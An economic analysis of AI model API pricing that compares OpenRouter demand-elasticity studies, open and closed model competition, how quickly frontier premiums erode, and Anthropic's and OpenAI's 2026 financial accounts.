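Two studies of OpenRouter, published in the same month, seem to disagree about whether AI models are becoming interchangeable. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed over 100 trillion tokens of requests. A line fitted across models showed that a 10% lower average price went with only 0.5–0.7% more total use. The authors infer that closed labs have pricing power in critical work and that models are not yet a commodity, though they expect buyers to become more sensitive to price as quality converges. They work at OpenRouter, which earns fees on requests to many companies' models, and at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

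The flat line doesn't show what would happen if a lab changed its price, because it compares different models. Better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which hides the effect of price. Suppose doubling any model's price cuts its sales by three quarters. Model A costs $1 and sells 100 units. Model B is better and would sell 400 units at $1, but it costs $2, so it also sells 100. A line through the two points is flat, even though buyers of both models are very sensitive to price.

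Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing hosts of the same open model on the same day. They regress the logarithm of each host's daily tokens on the logarithm of its price, controlling for each model's popularity that day and each host's usual share. They estimate an elasticity of 1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 10% gets about 11% more use. The standard error is 0.22, so the true value could be below one. When they drop these controls and compare all models and hosts together, the estimate falls to 0.55, which shows how much differences in quality can hide the effect of price.

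But an elasticity of 1.11 describes demand for one host's copy of an open model, and customers can get the same model from other hosts. If all hosts cut their prices together, none would win customers from the others, so total use would grow by less than the estimate implies. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than from customers. The estimate also excludes closed models, because their few hosts charge nearly identical prices, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't use it to predict how many customers they would lose by raising prices.

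Cheaper tokens would increase total spending only if the elasticity for the whole market were above one. Demirer and colleagues doubt that it is in the short run but say it may be over several years, as companies find new uses. The abstract of a later version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026), repeats the 90% price gap but gives no elasticity.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University, comes closer to measuring demand for a lab's own models. Individual models' prices hardly changed between August 2025 and February 2026, so Lisk grouped 53 models into 20 products, such as one developer's flagship models, whose average prices did change. The estimated elasticity is 0.78, but it depends on a guess about how much AI use the data leave out, and a smaller guess raises it to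 1.10.

| Study | What it compares | Whose demand it measures | Extra use with a 10% lower price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models | No single seller's, since quality varies along with price | 0.5–0.7% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open model | One host's | about 11% |
| Lisk | Groups of one developer's models over 27 weeks | One developer's group of models | about 8–11% |

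Lisk's firmer result is that customers switch more readily between two open models or two closed models than between an open model and a closed one. When one product's price rises by 1%, use of another product in the same group rises by 0.126% on average, while use of a product in the other group rises by only 0.008%. By this estimate, a price cut by Anthropic threatens OpenAI far more than an equal cut by a company hosting DeepSeek's models does. However, Lisk tested only the split between open and closed models. Since most open models are cheap, the result may partly reflect a split between cheap and expensive models. The data also end before the strong open models of summer 2026 came out.

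An elasticity below one would be odd for a company maximizing its current profit, because it could raise its price, sell less and still take in more money. Lisk suggests that labs may be holding prices down to attract users who will later find it hard to leave. The estimates may also be too low. The price cuts of summer 2026 should allow better estimates, because they changed the prices of individual closed models by large amounts.

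### Why don't buyers take the saving?

The 90% saving may be overstated, because Demirer and colleagues compared list prices for input and had no historical data on cache discounts, which matter most to heavy users of closed models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list price was $3 per million input tokens and more for output, but Aubakirova and colleagues found that OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.96 per million tokens for input and output combined.

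whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, suggests that buyers also pay for things that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability, customer support, privacy and a trusted brand. Benchmark scores alone explain only 10% of the variation in models' prices, which leaves plenty of room for such factors but doesn't show which of them matter.

The best-supported explanation is that closed models are better than their public scores suggest. The longer lag on private benchmarks supports this, as does SemiAnalysis's preference for Fable. Reliability probably matters too, given how much the hosts of open models vary. Security concerns are harder to assess. A company can keep its data away from China by running a Chinese model on American servers, as Airbnb does, but this doesn't address the House committees' worry about how the model behaves. None of these studies measures the effect of long-term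 contracts.

There is some evidence that users stay with a model out of habit. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, a far higher share than among those who started later. They argue that these users had found the first model that could do their job and built their systems around it. But the users could also have stayed because the model was still the best for that job.

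More recent data suggest that lower quality limited the use of open models more than habit did. Open models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway nearly doubled between June and August 2026. Cloutier and colleagues describe that summer as a breakout period, in which GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do much of the coding and agent work that had driven Anthropic's growth. The share would be unlikely to have risen so fast if contracts or habit had been the main obstacle. However, Vercel's customers already use a service built for switching between models, so a bank or hospital would probably switch more slowly.

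### Can the labs' own cheap models hold off open ones?

The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because frontier labs' models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. A customer who wants last year's capability at a low price can buy it from OpenAI.

Prices in September 2026 support this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists an open model that scores two points below Fable 5 on a widely used index and costs 30% as much, at about $3 for input and $15 for output. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and $10, and Woolf considers it comparable to OpenAI's top model, Astra. Among the cheapest models, the labs had not quite matched DeepSeek on price. GPT-6 Luna launched at $0.10 for input, $0.50 for output and $0.01 for cache reads, while DeepSeek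 V4 Flash cost $0.14, $0.28 and $0.0028 in April. A million-token agent job made up mostly of cache reads would cost about 1.7 cents on Luna and 0.8 cents on DeepSeek's model.

Tabarrok's argument would look weaker if customers kept moving to open models after the labs had cut their prices. That happened at least briefly on Vercel's gateway, where the open models' share was still rising in August, the first full month after the GPT-5.6 Luna price cut. Repetitive office and software tasks would be a good place to look for a longer trend, because Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain share there. It adds that closed labs may keep a lead in areas where they can learn from user feedback.

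It would also count against Tabarrok's argument if the labs could keep these customers only by charging close to cost, because competition from open models would then have taken away the labs' pricing power on such work.

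## Do the most capable models still earn a premium, and is it profit?

In September 2026, OpenAI's most capable model on sale, GPT-6 Astra, cost $10 for input and $50 for output, five times as much as GPT-6 Sol and a hundred times as much as GPT-6 Luna. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic lowered their top price to $8 for input and $40 for output, which was still twice the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and four times that of Claude Sonnet 5.5. *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, lists Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10.

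Customers do pay the higher prices. According to Sacra, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens processed in the week ending 18 August, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Opus cost over 20 times as much per token, so it probably brought in more money than Luna.

### What the market charges for capability

Across the whole market, the premium for capability has shrunk. Zhu estimated how steeply list prices rise with capability, using overlapping 13-month windows. In the first window, ending in February 2025, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 2.2 times as much (e^0.80). In the last, ending in July 2026, the ratio was about 1.6 (e^0.44).

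This estimate allows for error in the capability scores, but Zhu notes that the method understates the premium. Treating the scores as exact gives a fall from 3.5 times to 1.9 times. Contaminated benchmarks may instead make the premium look larger than it is. When Zhu left out the six benchmarks suspected of contamination, the median premium across the windows fell from 1.8 times to 1.5 times on the main estimate, and from 2.7 times to 1.6 times with the scores treated as exact.

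A smaller premium doesn't have to mean smaller markups, because more capable models usually cost more to run. Suppose a small model costs $1 to serve and sells for $2, while a large one costs $5 and sells for $10. If the large model's serving cost and price both halve, it goes from five times the small model's price to two and a half times, but both sellers still keep half of what they charge. Zhu's estimate also averages over many companies, so one lab could keep a high markup on the best model while competition narrows price differences everywhere else. Zhu cautions that in a market with subsidies and strategic pricing, list prices "may sit far from cost".

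### How long does a lead last?

A lab can charge extra for a model only until a cheaper one matches it, which often happened within weeks in the autumn of 2026. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to Astra in use, and considers Opus 5.5 better than Fable 5.1. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the first Astra's overall benchmark score at about 15% of the cost per task (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, 2026). It also found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon matched Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task, though Neon ranked below Fable overall (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

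| Cheaper model | Model it matched | Time after that model's release | Relative cost | Who undercut whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 21 days | 40% of list price | Anthropic, itself |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 26 days | 20% of list price | OpenAI, itself |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | 28 days | 20% of list price | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 2–3 months | 15% of cost per task | OpenAI, itself |
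| Gemini 4 Neon | Claude Fable 5.2 (coding) | same month | about 50% of cost per task | Google, Anthropic |

The third row is the least certain because it combines two of Woolf's judgments, that Astra is comparable to Fable and that GPT-6.1 Sol is comparable to Astra.

A lab can undercut its own model without losing pricing power, just as publishers sell a hardcover before the paperback so that impatient readers pay more. But publishers usually wait much longer than 26 days, and every customer who moves from Astra to Sol pays OpenAI 80% less per token. OpenAI and Anthropic also released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September, and each probably expected to lose some customers to the other if it waited.

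The labs can renew the premium by releasing another top model, as both did in November. So a single model's lead may last only a few weeks while the top tier stays expensive. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the price of a capability falls fastest when the capability is new.

A lab that falls behind may also grow more slowly. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144% in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models being weaker relative to the competition. He says users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while the rival model Astra was impressive. Astra can explain little of the slowdown, though, because it came out less than a month before the quarter ended. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

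### When a price cut raises the markup

A seller's markup is the share of the price left after the cost of serving one more request:

markup = (price − marginal cost) / price

Suppose a lab cuts its output price from $25 to $20 per million tokens while its serving cost falls from $10 to $6. Its markup rises from 60% of the price (15/25) to 70% (14/20). But it earns a dollar less on each million tokens, so it has to sell about 7% more tokens to make the same money.

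Those are the output prices of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but the costs are made up. In a launch statement quoted by Woolf, Anthropic wrote that the new model takes less computing to run than its predecessor and that the price reflects this. The statement doesn't give the size of the saving, and the markup rises only if cost falls by a larger percentage than price. Anthropic estimated that typical workloads cost customers 40% less on Opus 5.5, so serving them would also have to cost Anthropic 40% less for the markup to stay the same. If the markup started at 60% of the price, a 20% fall in cost would lower it to 47%, and a 60% fall would raise it to 73%.

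### What elasticity implies about the markup

The textbook rule for the most profitable price also links the markup to the price elasticity, *e*. A seller that raises its price by 1% earns 1% of the price more on each unit it still sells, but loses *e*% of its sales, each of which would have earned price minus cost. At the most profitable price, the gain and the loss are equal:

*p* = *e* × (*p* − *c*), so (*p* − *c*) / *p* = 1 / *e*

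An elasticity of 1.43 therefore goes with a markup of 70%, and as the elasticity approaches one, the markup approaches 100%.

The elasticities from OpenRouter fit this rule badly. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 1.11 implies that a company hosting an open-weight model keeps 90% of the price as markup. That is hard to believe of companies that sell the same model side by side, and Gundlach and colleagues reasoned that such companies sell close to cost. Lisk's main estimate for the labs' own products, 0.78, is below one, so no markup is consistent with the rule. Imprecise estimates are part of the problem, because a small error in an elasticity near one greatly changes the implied markup. The 95% interval around 1.11 extends to about 1.54, which would imply a markup of 65%. The rule also assumes that sellers maximize current profit, while many AI companies are trying to grow.

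### What the companies' accounts include

Anthropic published its accounts in October and November 2026, when it registered to sell shares to the public. In the first half of the year, its cost of revenue was $2.4 billion on revenue of $16.28 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That implies a gross margin of about 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If the markup were also 85%, the rule would put the elasticity of demand for Claude at about 1.17, close to the OpenRouter estimates.

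But a gross margin is an average over everything sold, and it leaves out most of Anthropic's computing costs. Sacra's figures imply that computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half, of which at least $6.5 billion was not counted in cost of revenue. Most of that presumably went to research and training. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but that exceeds Sacra's total for all computing, so it may include other research costs.) When cheaper models catch up within weeks, a lab has to keep paying for research to keep charging a premium, so the gross margin overstates how profitable the premium is.

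The quarterly figures count all computing. Those for the first two quarters' computing follow from Sacra's totals and ratios.

| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

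Each extra dollar of revenue came with about 32 cents of extra computing costs in the second quarter and about 80 cents in the third.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to two items. One was $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which cost "significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic would have broken even if that capacity had cost 12% less. The other was a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

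Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donation charge and the shares it gives staff as pay. This margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. Adjusted profit for the first nine months, which also excludes settlement costs, was $4.1 billion, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). Staff shares are a real cost to a company's owners, so the adjusted figures overstate profitability, but the unadjusted figures include a donation charge unrelated to token prices.

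Price cuts had only a small effect on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The company estimated that new model prices and contractual discounts lowered it by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports. That is between 3% and 4% of revenue. Opus 5.5 came out eight days before the quarter ended, so most of the effect of its lower price will fall in the fourth quarter.

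Anthropic names further price cuts as a risk in its filing. Kahn reports that many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that Anthropic offers lower token rates to customers who sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimum spending. According to Sacra, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, less than it took in during that quarter.

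OpenAI's losses are much larger. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Companies choose their own adjustments, so this figure may not exclude the same costs as Anthropic's. In 2025, OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. These losses don't show that OpenAI sells tokens for less than they cost to serve, because the losses also include spending on research and the free version of ChatGPT.

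Outsiders can't calculate the markup on a particular model from these accounts. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic's filing gives no token volumes and no revenue or cost per token. Anthropic also doesn't disclose what it pays each of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose marketplaces together bring in more than 40% of its revenue. Strauss and O'Reilly want the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, to require such figures, as it does for the cost and price of a barrel of oil.

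### Better value or subsidized prices?

Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a note for the data company PitchBook, argues that expensive models earn their premium and that sellers subsidize the cheapest ones. The first half of the argument rests on the cost of failure. Rolfes imagines an agent that reads 60,000 tokens and writes 12,000 on each attempt at a job. A failed attempt costs $17, or about ten minutes of a worker's time. If an attempt costs *a* in tokens and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a finished job is

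(*a* + $17 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Assumed success rate | Cost per finished job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.60 | 90% | $2.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.26 | 88% | $2.62 |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | $0.13 | 75% | $5.83 |

The formula gives a good reason to pay more for a reliable model. With a 15-point advantage in success rate, Opus is a better buy than Muse Spark whenever a failure costs more than $2.24. With a 5-point advantage, the threshold is $7.93. But Rolfes assumed the success rates, so the note isn't evidence that Anthropic's models have such an advantage. If Gemini also succeeded 90% of the time, it would finish the job for $2.18 and be a better buy than Opus.

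To measure the subsidy, Rolfes estimates that a frontier model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens to serve. At the midpoint of $7, Opus has a gross margin of 72% at its price of $25, while Muse Spark loses 65 cents per dollar of sales at $4.25. Rolfes argues that Meta can afford this because it earns its money from advertising. However, the calculation uses the same serving cost for every model and leaves out what customers pay for input. If GPT-6 Luna also cost $7 to serve, OpenAI would lose $6.50 on every million output tokens it sells at 50 cents. Small models such as Luna probably cost far less to serve.

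"Subsidized" can also mean that customers' payments don't cover the cost of research. OpenAI's prices are plainly subsidized in that sense, since its losses exceed its revenue. The claim that prices don't cover serving costs is much weaker, at least for Anthropic, whose customers paid nearly seven times its cost of revenue in the first half of 2026.

Rolfes proposed in July that if OpenAI or Anthropic cut the price of a flagship model by 15% or more before 31 August, it would mean the market was in a price war and the premium was not holding. OpenAI's temporary discount on GPT-5.6 Sol met that condition ten days before the deadline. Anthropic kept the price of Opus unchanged until September, as Rolfes had thought likely.

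In an interview for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Rolfes said that Anthropic can more than offset falling prices if use of Claude grows faster than prices fall. Revenue would then keep growing, but profit also depends on the cost of serving the extra use.

### Does scarce computing hold prices up?

A shortage of chips can keep prices high even when models are close substitutes, because a lab gains little by attracting customers it has no capacity to serve. Anthropic must have been short of capacity in the third quarter, because it paid extra for $5 billion of short-term computing. It even rents more than 220,000 chips from SpaceX, which owns the competing AI lab xAI, for $1.25 billion a month (PitchBook, 2026).

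Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that has to pay for its planes whether or not the seats are full. Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. While some of that capacity is idle, serving one more request costs very little. Once all of it is in use, Anthropic has to rent more at short notice or turn customers away.

The markup on one more request can therefore be lower than the markup in a lab's accounts. Suppose a lab contracted early for computing that costs $3 per million output tokens, and sells those tokens for $20. Its accounts show a markup of 85% of the price. If the same computing now costs $6 at short notice, the markup on another million tokens is only 70%. The lab earns the other 15 points because it signed early, and it will lose them when the contract ends if computing is still scarce.

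A chip shortage could also explain why labs undercut their own best models. Suppose a million output tokens from a top model cost $20 to serve and sell for $50, so the lab earns $1.50 over cost for each dollar of computing. A newer model that does the same work costs $6 to serve and sells for $20, so it earns $2.33 over cost per dollar of computing. A lab with a fixed number of chips makes more money from the newer model if it has enough customers to keep the chips in use. It may have to lower the price to attract them, so token prices can fall even while chips remain scarce.

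A chip shortage doesn't explain well why the labs' models cost more than open-weight ones. Both run on similar chips, so a shortage should raise the price of both, yet open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Either the closed models need much more computing per token, or customers pay extra for something else, such as quality that the benchmarks miss.

If the shortage ended, prices could fall a long way even if rival models didn't improve. According to Sacra, Anthropic has committed to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It would owe much of this money even if customers left, and a lab with idle chips gains from any sale that covers the small cost of running them.
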